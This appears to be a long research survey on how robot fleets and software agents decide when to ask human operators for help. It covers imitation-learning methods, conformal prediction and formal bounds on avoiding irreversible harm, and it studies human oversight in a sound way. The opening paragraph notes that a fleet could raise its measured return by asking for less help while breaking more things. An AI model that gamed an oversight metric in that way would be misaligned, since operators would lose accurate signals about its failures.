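N is the number of robots and M the number of operators. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and operator time is measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks while 10 operators work for a total of 50,000 steps. The return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 501, or about 0.2. If the robots completed only 800 tasks but needed 20,000 steps of help, the return would be about 0.4. A fleet can therefore raise its return by learning to ask for less help. Failures lower the return only when they reduce the number of completed tasks or add operator time, so a fleet could improve its return while breaking more things.

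The researchers simulated 100 robots and 10 operators for 10,000 steps on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and manipulating a cube with a robotic hand. The operators were programs that had already mastered the tasks. C.U.R. completed the most tasks on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Adding operators didn't always improve the return. On the walking tasks, the return was highest with 10 operators, and fleets with 50 operators completed about as many tasks as fleets with 25.

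### Teaching first and rescuing later

C.U.R. applies its full ranking only after an initial period. For the first 1,000 steps of the two-legged task, the first 250 of the four-legged task and the first 2,500 of the hand task, it leaves stuck robots where they are, and operators teach the robots that can still move.

The teaching period can help because robots that fall less often need fewer operators to stand them up. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 20 steps, and an operator needs five steps to stand it up. Keeping 100 such robots on their feet would take 20 operators working constantly, so 10 operators would never have time to teach. Once the robots can walk for 200 steps between falls, two or three operators are enough. In the experiments, a single operator responsible for 100 robots did run out of time to teach, because the robots failed faster than one person could reset them.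 C.U.R. also did better with the teaching period than without it.

In the hand task, the switch to rescuing came too early. C.U.R. caused more dropped cubes than the alternatives, and its advantage in return was smaller there. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard for the robots to learn in the time available, so rescued robots mostly dropped the cube again.

To test what the robots had learned, the researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, during which operators reset stuck robots but did not teach them. The table shows how many tasks the fleet completed.

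| How operators chose robots during training | Two legs | Four legs | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots, then stuck ones | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger's measures combined, then stuck robots | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| Expert program in control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

On the hand task, random allocation taught the robots better than C.U.R. did, with 22% more successes. The researchers had set random allocation to use about as much operator time as C.U.R., but it led to fewer resets, which add nothing to the training data, so operators could spend more of that time teaching. Random selection was surprisingly hard to beat here, as it was with labels for language models.

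The designers chose the length of the teaching period by hand for each task. A better signal might be how long a robot keeps working after a rescue. If it fails again almost immediately, the operator's time is better spent teaching it. Both approaches assume that stuck robots can safely wait, which may be true of a robot on a warehouse floor but not of one blocking a road.

The advantage also shrank on real machines. In a test with four robot arms pushing small cubes and two people helping over the internet, C.U.R. beat the alternatives on every measure, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues give two reasons. Risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from a simulator's exact measurements. People also choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, whereas the simulated operators always made the same one. If a person sometimes goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the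 networks trained on those moves may make different predictions even though either way would work. The robot then appears uncertain and asks for help it doesn't need.

### One estimate in place of two

Several later systems replace the separate measures of novelty and risk with a single signal. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) measures uncertainty with the training loss of a single policy, so it doesn't require training an ensemble. It also leaves out ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, which needs extra data and training time.

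Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained one network to predict when an expert would step in. The network learns to assign −1 to the expert's moves and +1 to robot moves that differ too much from the expert's. Training also passes these values back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the robot learns to act like the expert, the values fall and the robot asks less often.

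In a driving simulator, a robot trained in this way completed 82% of its test drives after about 2,000 steps of expert help, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert drove for 24% of the training steps under the new method and 21% under ThriftyDAgger, so the gain seems to come from asking for help at better moments. In one example, the car ahead turned suddenly and the networks in an ensemble disagreed no more than usual, although the expert would have intervened. When the network didn't pass values back to earlier steps, success fell to 57%.

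The ThriftyDAgger paper argued against relying on differences between the robot's moves and the operator's, because a large difference may be harmless while a gripper moves through empty air, and a tiny one may ruin its grasp. The driving results suggest that such differences can still be a good guide when the network also looks ahead. But the expert was a program that could always supply the right action, and Cai and colleagues didn't test the method with people.

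Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, used real robots that share operators. Their detector compares a robot's attempt so far with recorded demonstrations and calls an operator if even the closest demonstration is too different. The robot then rewinds to a point before things went wrong while a person puts the objects back. Rewinding produces a more useful lesson because even a skilled operator may struggle to continue from a failure, such as when a mug the robot was meant to hang up has fallen on its side.

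Rewinding required more intervention at first, but after two rounds of retraining the share of time needing intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a method that requires constant supervision. Yu and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of nearly 95% over four tasks, although a more detailed comparison gives about 80% for hanging the mug. The detector also reacts only after a robot has gone off course, and sometimes late. A late alert is acceptable when somebody can pick up the mug, but a safety escalation has to arrive before the damage happens.

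### Whether the operator can help

ThriftyDAgger and Fleet-DAgger both assume that an operator who takes over will do well. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, dropped this assumption for robots that explore tunnels. Their system learns from past missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with an operator's help. An alert receives a reward of 6 to 11 if the operator responds and the robot then explores new ground, and a penalty of 1 if the response achieves nothing. If nobody responds, the alert receives a reward of 1 if the robot stays stuck and a penalty of 1 if it gets moving by itself.

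In simulations and a study with a physical robot, this approach made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts. It supported novices better without making experts perform worse. The system decides when to request help during a mission but doesn't use that help to teach the robot, so it covers only half of the problem. However, it does compare the robot with the operator, which learning to defer requires.

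Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, applied a similar idea to software agents that carry out tasks on websites. When a small model fails, the system looks up similar past failures and asks a stronger language model for a demonstration only if the stronger model usually solved them or there are too few to judge. Combined with a method for picking the most useful steps of each demonstration, this reduced calls to the stronger model by 22.6% on average, with about the same success rate. In one of the tests, the stronger model could solve only 84 of the 125 tasks, so without this filter a large share of the calls would have produced no useful demonstration.

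This filter suits informative queries better than safety escalations. An operator who doesn't know how to finish a task may still see that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, and telling it to stop takes much less skill than demonstrating the solution.

### Cheaper lessons

Taking over a robot's controls to resolve a simple misunderstanding uses more human attention than necessary. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that can act, ask a short question or request a demonstration. The robot generates several possible plans and predicts their outcomes. A model that handles both images and text then estimates how likely each plan is to match the instruction, and how likely none of them is to match.

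A method called *conformal prediction* turns these estimates into a shortlist. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off at which the shortlist includes the right answers at least 90% of the time. If one plan makes the shortlist, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks the user to clarify, for example whether they meant the left or the right. If the only entry is "none of the above", it asks the operator to take over and uses the correction for training. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the past cases, and it counts every error equally, whether the result is a scratched table or a broken arm.

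Lessons can also wait until after the robot's attempt. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), the operator doesn't have to watch the robot work. After a failed attempt, the system finds the moments when the robot was most uncertain and presents three short clips. The operator picks the one that most needs correcting and demonstrates what to do from there. This leaves the operator free while the robot is working, when a safety escalation might need an immediate answer.

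Fleets can also waste human effort on redundant demonstrations. If ten robots reach the same unfamiliar doorway, Fleet-DAgger may rank all ten highly, although one demonstration might be enough for the whole fleet. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this redundancy by giving less value to a demonstration that overlaps with others. According to the UT Austin Swarm Lab (2024), the method achieved up to 3.37 times the return on human effort of earlier approaches in simulations of 100 robots, with particular gains when connections were unstable. *IIFL* (2023) drops Fleet-DAgger's simplifying assumption that every operator would make the same move.

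*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes furthest in having operators teach first and rescue later. Operators demonstrate the task and correct the robots' attempts until the robots have a reasonable policy. After that, they only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot fails, the system searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and gives those more weight in training. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

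This greatly reduces the skill each answer requires, but a person still has to label and reset every attempt, so the work grows with the fleet. The robots also need successes to copy. If all 96 fail in the same way, an operator has to show them what to do. The method exposes its weaknesses by letting robots fail, which does little harm when the result is a badly packed phone that someone can repack.

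## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can learn from its mistakes as long as somebody can repair the damage, but when a mistake might be permanent, it has to learn what is dangerous without trying it. Theorists have proved that an agent can do this while asking its operator about a shrinking share of its decisions, though the proof relies on strong assumptions about the operator and the work. The proof uses safety escalations and informative queries for separate reasons, and puts an upper bound on how many of each the agent needs.

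### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to press one of two unfamiliar buttons. One leads permanently to a state where every step earns a reward of 1, and the other leads permanently to a state where every step earns 0. Plaut and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem. The agent can't test a button first, because pressing it is irreversible, so it has to guess. Over T steps, a wrong guess loses nearly T in reward.

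Regret captures this loss only if it compares the agent with an operator who started in the same state and chose their own actions. Some definitions instead compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell incurs no regret, because every action there is equally bad.

Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, which removes the problem. Some researchers tell the agent in advance what is safe, and a few let it ask. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which calls places like Hell "traps", derived an early regret bound for an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor. The bound covers a finite list of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. A *state* is everything about the agent's situation that bears on its choice. In a long enough job, such an agent could ask about every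 state, but an agent that reads files and emails almost never meets exactly the same state twice.

### Why occasional questions can fail

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent that can ask for help must still either keep asking about a fixed share of its decisions or face environments where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the operator could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

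The proof builds an environment in which the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses between two actions. The range is split into equal sections, and in each one, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action varies from section to section with no pattern, so an answer about one section doesn't help in the next.

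With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 900,000 decisions in those sections and gets about half of them wrong. If a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of finishing the job is about 1 in 77,000.

The construction needs far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps. If there were as many sections as steps, the proof's risk limit would make each mistake so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of about 61%. A suitable number of sections exists if the agent asks about a vanishing share of its decisions.

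The agent fails in this environment because the operator's rule switches too often for a limited number of answers to describe it. Sudden danger isn't the cause, since the risks rise and fall gradually.

### Similar states, similar risks

Two assumptions together restore hope. One is that the operator follows a rule from a family simple enough to learn, such as thresholds. The other, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*, is that an action that is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the action the operator would take there. The assumption is that, for any two states s and s′,

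|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states, and L limits how quickly the risk of reusing an answer can grow with distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L were 0.01 per millimetre, applying a doctor's decision about one spot to the other would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance that didn't rely on size alone and put the two spots far apart.

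The assumption holds if the operator always picks the safest action and the risk of each action changes gradually between states. Without it, the agent can fail even when the operator follows a simple rule. Plaut and colleagues showed this in their earlier paper for an operator who does one thing inside a single interval and another outside it, like someone who rejects only the narrow band of compression levels that leaves stripes. If one wrong action is fatal, the agent has to find that band before making a mistake there, and because the band is narrow, an agent that rarely asks will probably miss it.

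### Asking for safety and asking to learn

The algorithm in the later paper combines a learner, which proposes an action at every step, with a separate record of the operator's answers from unfamiliar states. Before the job starts, the designer chooses k, the expected number of learning queries over T steps, and ε, the distance beyond which a state counts as unfamiliar. At each step the agent does the following:

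1. It gets a proposed action from the learner and decides at random, with probability k/T, whether to draw a learning query.
2. It searches the record for the nearest state in which the operator chose the proposed action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or the record has none, the agent asks the operator, obeys, and adds the answer to the record.
4. If that state is within ε, the agent carries out its own proposal. It asks the operator only if it drew a learning query, and the answer goes to the learner.

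Suppose an agent is clearing old files from a disk and judges similarity by age, with ε set to five days. Its record starts with two answers from the operator, who deleted a file 400 days old and kept one 20 days old.

| Age of file | Proposal | Nearest recorded file with that answer | Learning query drawn? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 days | Delete | 3 days away | No | Deletes the file without asking |
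| 200 days | Delete | 200 days away | No | Asks, keeps the file as instructed and records the answer |
| 18 days | Keep | 2 days away | Yes | Keeps the file, asks and passes the answer to the learner |
| 398 days | Keep | 198 days away | Yes | Asks, deletes the file as instructed, records the answer and passes it to the learner |

The agent asks about the 398-day-old file even though the operator deleted one of a similar age, because the learner proposed keeping it and the operator has never kept a file of about that age. The test checks whether the operator has chosen the proposed action for a similar file, so it detects unfamiliar proposals as well as unfamiliar files.

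If the operator answers a learning query by saying that the 18-day-old file should be deleted, the agent still keeps the file and uses the answer only for learning. Few designers would want that in a real system. Obeying the answer wouldn't weaken the guarantee, because the agent would then do exactly what the operator would have done.

The paper allows many kinds of learner. One kind takes a weighted vote among candidate rules. After each answer, the learner cuts the weight of every rule that got the case wrong to about 37% of its previous value, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The agent picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the vote.

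### Why the learner misses most safety answers

In the table, the operator's answer about the 200-day-old file never reaches the learner, although the operator has already spent time answering. A safety answer reaches the learner only if the agent also drew a learning query on that step.

The learner's guarantee, the (T/k)R(k) bound, depends on drawing cases at random regardless of difficulty, whereas safety escalations select cases by difficulty. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 steps are unfamiliar, and that the learner is wrong on half of those but on only 1% of the rest. Its true error rate is then about 1.5%. If the agent draws a learning query on 2% of steps, the learner sees about 200 answers and is wrong on about three of them, which is also 1.5%. If it saw all 100 safety answers as well, it would be wrong on about 52 of 298, or 17%. It would then favour rules that do well in unfamiliar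 states, where the agent asks anyway, over rules that do well where the agent acts alone.

The learner's proposals also help determine which states count as unfamiliar, so its mistakes would influence its training data. To prevent this, the algorithm gives the learner a simulated history in which the agent always did what the learner proposed, even on steps where the operator overruled it. Because this history leaves out the safety escalations, the learner's usual guarantee still applies.

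This makes the proof work for a wide range of learners, but it leaves much of the operator's feedback unused for learning. If the agent draws learning queries on 1% of steps, the learner misses 99 of every 100 safety answers. Those answers still reduce later escalations, because each one makes the states around it familiar.

### What the guarantee promises

Let R be a limit on the expected number of steps on which the learner's proposal differs from the operator's choice. Plaut and colleagues prove that

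expected irreversible harm ≤ L · ε · R,

where harm is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the operator, added up over all steps. A wrong proposal does harm only if the agent carries it out, which happens only within ε of a state where the operator chose the same action. By local generalization, each such mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. There are at most R of them on average.

The expected number of questions is of order

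k + R + C/εⁿ,

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and C depends on the number of actions and on how widely the states vary. The k questions are the learning queries. The R term covers unfamiliar states where the learner's proposal was wrong. The last term covers unfamiliar states where it was right. Any two of those that share an answer must be more than ε apart, or the later one would have been familiar, and only so many points fit into a space at that spacing. With ε at a tenth of the range, about 10 fit along a line, but about 1,000 fit in a cube.

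The paper sets k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The figures below apply these settings to a job of 100 million steps, with L and C set to 1 and constants and logarithms omitted.

| Dimensions (n) | Learning queries (k) | Unfamiliarity term (C/εⁿ) | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 22 million | 4.6 million | 0.22 |
| 10 | 43 million | 19 million | 0.43 |
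| 20 | 64 million | 42 million | 0.64 |

In one dimension, an algorithm designed to prevent catastrophe uses 99% of its questions for learning, because the agent can soon cover a line with safety answers but needs a lot of practice before the learner stops making mistakes. At a minute each, a million questions would take one person about eight years, although that person would be supervising 100 million decisions. For a rule as simple as a threshold, the logarithm, which is one of the omitted factors, would by itself raise the limit on harm from 0.01 to about 0.14.

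The guarantee is almost worthless in 20 dimensions, where the two terms add up to more questions than there are steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that in high dimensions the number of questions grows only slightly more slowly than the number of steps. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking questions.

The limit on total harm falls as the job gets longer, even though harm can only accumulate. This is because the designer sets k and ε in advance for the whole job, and a longer job calls for a smaller ε and more queries overall. In one dimension, the limit is 0.1 for 10,000 steps and 0.01 for 100 million, while learning queries fall from 10% of steps to 1%.

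The same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the operator would. For this result, a step counts as harmful if it might send the agent somewhere the operator wouldn't have gone. If the total harm is at most δ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected reward at any step is at most about δ below the operator's, so over T steps it loses at most about δT. With δ at 0.01 and T at 100 million, that is about a million out of a possible 100 million. The agent is compared with an operator who follows their own path from the same starting point, so an agent that ended up in Hell would still be compared with that operator, not with the best it could do from Hell.

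### Dividing a fixed number of questions

Plaut and colleagues chose their settings so that both the harm and the share of steps with questions would shrink in longer jobs. They didn't work out how best to divide a fixed number of questions, but their bounds allow a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. R is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the harm is roughly proportional to ε/k. With a budget of B questions, and leaving out the R term, the problem is to

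minimise ε/k subject to k + C/εⁿ = B.

Write u for C/εⁿ, the number of safety escalations. Since ε is proportional to u^(−1/n), the smallest harm comes from making k · u^(1/n) as large as possible. At the best split, moving one question between the two uses gains nothing. This requires 1/k = 1/(nu), so k = nu and

k = nB/(n + 1), u = B/(n + 1).

Learning therefore gets n/(n + 1) of the budget, whatever the values of C, L and T, which is half in one dimension, 80% in four and 90% in nine. Safety escalations get a smaller share in higher dimensions because halving ε takes 2ⁿ times as many of them, whereas doubling the learning queries roughly halves the number of mistakes in any dimension. In the one-dimensional example, dividing the same 1.01 million questions equally between the two would lower the limit on harm about 25-fold.

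The answer is sensitive to how fast the learner improves. If its mistakes fell only in proportion to √k, learning's share would be n/(n + 2), which is a third in one dimension.

Staffing a team by these fractions would be a mistake. They minimise an upper bound on harm in the worst environment that fits the assumptions, and the split that minimises this bound may do little to reduce the harm that actually occurs. An agent that mostly handles the same few kinds of file might meet 300 unfamiliar states where the formula allows for 10,000, leaving most of the questions set aside for safety unused. The formula also counts questions rather than minutes, and it ignores timing. Learning queries arrive at a steady rate, but unfamiliar states are concentrated in the first days of a job and the days after any change, so a team sized for the average day would be too small on those days.

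The calculation also leaves out safety escalations about familiar dangers, because the algorithm escalates only what is unfamiliar. In the backup example, checking a copy before erasing the original was worth $20 every time. If the operator normally erases originals without checking, the agent will learn to do the same, and the resulting harm won't count toward the bound, which measures only how much worse the agent does than the operator. Handling a familiar danger that never goes away requires pricing each check against the loss it prevents.

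### A pessimist with one test for asking

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of distance. It starts with a possibly infinite list of descriptions of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. To choose an action, it takes the most probable descriptions until their total probability passes a level β, then follows the plan whose worst case across those descriptions is best.

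Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% to four descriptions. With β at 0.95, it considers the first three. If running a script would be worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under those descriptions, and not running it would be worth 0.5 under all of them, the agent doesn't run it. With β at 0.85, the agent would consider only the first two and run the script.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it also needs a reason to defer to the operator. At each step, it randomly draws one description of the world and one guess about the operator's policy, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the operator would do. The agent lets the operator choose the action if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. With the script, the agent's worst-case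 value is 0.5. If the operator's estimated value is 0.9 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 20% of the time.

This single test does much of what Plaut and colleagues use two triggers to do. The agent asks more often when the operator seems to have more to offer, whether a safer action or a better one. Over time, it performs at least as well as the operator, and its probability of asking goes to zero. It can also outperform the operator. For example, if the operator flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

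The safety result is unusual because nobody has to tell the agent what a catastrophe is. For any event that has never happened, the agent's list includes a description that matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can separate the two descriptions until the event happens, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps the gloomy one in mind and avoids causing the event. The chance that it ever causes the event for the first time without the operator choosing the action is at most

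(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true description and c is the initial probability of the gloomy description divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, keeping this chance below 1% takes a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the operator makes every decision could raise w a great deal before the agent takes over.

This approach gives no limit on how many questions the agent will ask, which is a weakness when dividing a budget. The results describe what happens eventually, and Cohen and Hutter explain that traps rule out regret bounds in environments as general as theirs. The calculations are also intractable unless the list of descriptions is very simple. Plaut and colleagues give up that generality and can therefore limit the number of questions.

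### What the operator has to get right

The guarantees are limited by how safe the operator is. An operator with a 1 in 100 million chance of causing catastrophe at each step would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 100 million steps, and an agent that matched the operator perfectly would do no better. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no operator is almost always safe at a task, it may be better not to use an agent for it.

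A wrong answer can also spread to similar cases, as it did with the hull rule. If the operator mistakenly deletes the 200-day-old file, the agent will skip the safety check whenever the learner proposes deleting a file 195 to 205 days old.

Both approaches also rely on the operator to supply the action, whereas many working agents propose an action and ask the operator to approve it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken it themselves. The theorems therefore don't cover an operator who reads a proposed command, sees nothing wrong and approves it.

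A usable measure of distance may be even harder to find than a reliable operator. The algorithm needs exact distances to the states in its record, though it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of each state. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Text similarity would be a dangerous substitute for an agent that runs commands, because one misplaced space can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes everything on the disk. Embeddings might capture meaning better, but they have far too many dimensions. Even with 784 dimensions, the fewest in the customer-question experiments by Réveillard and colleagues, Plaut and colleagues' setting for k would make the agent ask on about 99% of 100 million steps.

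The algorithm also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its state and knows which family of rules the operator's rule belongs to. For a job of that length, the standard limit on the number of candidate rules would be about four billion, even for a family as simple as thresholds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The theory also doesn't determine how large the budget should be, since Plaut and colleagues leave the trade-off between harm and questions open. With the best split, doubling the budget cuts the bound on harm to a quarter in one dimension, but only to a little under half in nine. Whether either reduction is worth the extra hours depends on how valuable human attention is and how bad a catastrophe would be, neither of which appears in the bounds.

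### When nobody can answer

An agent may meet an unfamiliar state after the operator has gone home or the budget has run out. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent with no operator, on the grounds that having a human supervise every deployed system may be impractical. At each step, the agent can follow an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs, or abstain and earn zero. The policy can earn at most 1 per step but can lose any amount.

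If inputs can be extremely unfamiliar, an agent that always acts on its first step, regardless of the input, can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this because they begin by trying every option once. If every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret will shrink, because it has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. Liaw and Plaut's agent therefore experiments only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and abstains outside it. When the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, but the bound is useful mainly in low dimensions.

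An agent with an overworked operator can also abstain where that is safe, but then it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. If it leaves an unfamiliar file alone on Friday evening, it knows no more about the file on Monday morning, and the operator still has to answer its question.

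## Questions that serve safety and learning at once

An agent that finds an unfamiliar build file can ask "May I delete build files in this folder?" rather than "May I delete this file?", which would cover only that file. Software generates build files from source code and can usually generate them again. The answer to the broader question covers the current file and hundreds of later ones, so the same message works as both a safety escalation and an informative query.

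But the operator answers the broader question without seeing most of the files it covers. If a colleague has saved the only copy of a report among the build files, an operator asked about it by name would probably refuse to delete it, but one who had already approved deleting the whole class would not be asked. A wrong answer to the narrow question loses one file, whereas the agent keeps acting on a wrong answer to the broad question until somebody notices.

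### When the broader question pays

Suppose the operator's time is worth $2 a minute. A question about one file takes 30 seconds, or $1. The question about the folder takes three minutes, or $6, because the operator has to think about what else might be in it. Approval for the whole folder has a 5% chance of being too permissive. If it is, somebody needs 2% of the files it covers, and each of those costs $200 to replace. An operator who looked at every file would catch all of these.

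The expected loss on each file under the broad permission is 0.05 × 0.02 × $200 = $0.20. For n files, the narrow questions cost n dollars and the broad one costs 6 + 0.2n, so the broad question is cheaper from eight files upwards. In general, it pays when

n(c − qrH) > C,

where c is the cost of a narrow question, C the cost of the broad one, q the chance that the answer is too permissive, r the share of covered files that somebody then needs, and H the loss on each of them.

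| Chance that the answer is too permissive | Expected loss per file | Broad question pays from |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.04 | 7 files |
| 5% | $0.20 | 8 files |
| 15% | $0.60 | 16 files |
| 20% | $0.80 | 31 files |
| 25% | $1.00 | never |

At 25%, the expected loss on each file equals the burden of asking about it, so the broad question isn't worthwhile however many files there are. An informative query is normally more valuable when its answer will be used more often, but here each additional use adds to the expected damage as well as to the effort saved.

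The result changes if somebody notices the first loss and the agent goes back to asking about each file. A wrong answer then costs at most $200, plus questions the agent would have asked anyway. Even at 25%, the broad question would be worth asking for any folder with at least 75 files. Broad permissions therefore suit actions whose mistakes people notice quickly.

Better wording can also lower the risk. The question "May I delete build files in this folder if their source code is still there?" adds a condition that the agent can check for itself and that would keep it from deleting the stray report.

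### Asking which side effects are acceptable

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) work out which permission questions an agent should ask when it can ask only a few. They model the agent's job as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action earns a reward and moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities. Each state is a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean.

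The agent knows what every action does to every feature, but it doesn't know which changes its operator would mind. Some features are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the operator says otherwise. This keeps it safe even if it never asks anything, so the benefit of asking is the better plan that a "yes" would allow.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes all go through a closed door, and the faster ones also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. The robot has no reason to ask about a third box or another door, because its best plan wouldn't disturb them no matter what the operator said about everything else.

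The algorithm finds the features worth asking about by planning as if the operator would allow everything and noting which features that plan would change. It then locks some of those features, plans again, and repeats this until no new features appear. In the example, it has to plan for only 5 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

The agent may then interrupt the operator once, with a question about at most k features. It chooses the features by *minimax regret*, which means picking the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is how much worse the agent's plan turns out than if it had asked the best possible question of the same size.

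Suppose a safe route takes 10 minutes, crossing the carpet would take 2, and going through the door would take 4. The robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the operator refuses but would have allowed the door, so the robot takes 6 minutes longer than necessary. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the operator refuses but would have allowed the carpet, so the robot takes 8 minutes longer than necessary. So it should ask about the carpet.

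This method doesn't require an estimate of how likely the operator is to agree, which helps an agent that has just started a job. But it can waste a question on a request the operator will probably refuse. If the operator would allow the carpet 5% of the time and the door 95% of the time, asking about the carpet would save 0.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 for the door.

### How much careful selection helps

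Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finds a question with the smallest maximum regret, often without comparing every possible question. Suppose 40 routes each cross a different carpet, each route is slightly slower than the last, and the robot can ask about two carpets. There are 780 pairs of carpets, but the algorithm can stop after comparing the three pairs from the three fastest routes. In other layouts, it has to compare every pair.

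They tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets and one route that avoided them all. The method matched an exhaustive search in much less time. A greedy method, which starts with the features needed for the most attractive plan, often did just as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked. Careful selection helped most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. These were simulations, and no person answered the questions.

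The wording of a question also matters. An operator may object if the robot leaves a door open, but not if it closes the door behind it. When the researchers added this possibility, the robot using the greedy method asked two things about the door in its two-part question: whether it could leave the door open, and whether it could open the door and close it again. With the minimax method, it asked about the door in one part and the carpet in the other, because permission to leave the door open would save it only the one step of closing it.

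The researchers also suggest asking about one box if all boxes are certain to have the same status. This is another form of the broad question about build files, and it is safe only if that certainty is justified.

### When the agent has no safe plan

An agent may start without a plan it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the agent asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It has an estimate of how likely the operator is to allow each change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

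Suppose a robot has two routes to a switch. Both require opening the same door, which the operator has a 50% chance of allowing. One route also requires moving a box and the other crossing a rug, and the operator has a 60% chance of allowing each. Asking about the door first is more efficient, even though a "yes" is less likely, because a "no" rules out both routes. It takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for a robot that always asks next about the action most likely to be allowed on the route most likely to be allowed.

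The method scores each question by its progress towards both possible endings. To find a safe plan, the robot needs permission for at least one feature in every set of refusals that would be just enough to block all routes. Here those sets are the door alone, and the box and rug together. To prove that no safe plan exists, it needs a refusal on every route. The score is

P(yes) × share of blocking sets the feature is in + P(no) × share of routes the feature is in.

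The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while the box and the rug each score 0.5.

Choosing questions by this score can still waste some of them. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is 90% for the door and 10% each for the box and the rug, which gives the robot only a 17% chance of finding a safe route. Using the score, the robot asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a second method, which estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, it starts with the box or the rug and needs 2.09.

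In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Calculating that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either method took. Zhang and colleagues haven't proved a limit on how many extra questions their methods ask. In the worst case, the agent asks about every unknown feature, but it always ends with a correct conclusion. Once it has a safe plan, it can use any remaining questions to look for a better one.

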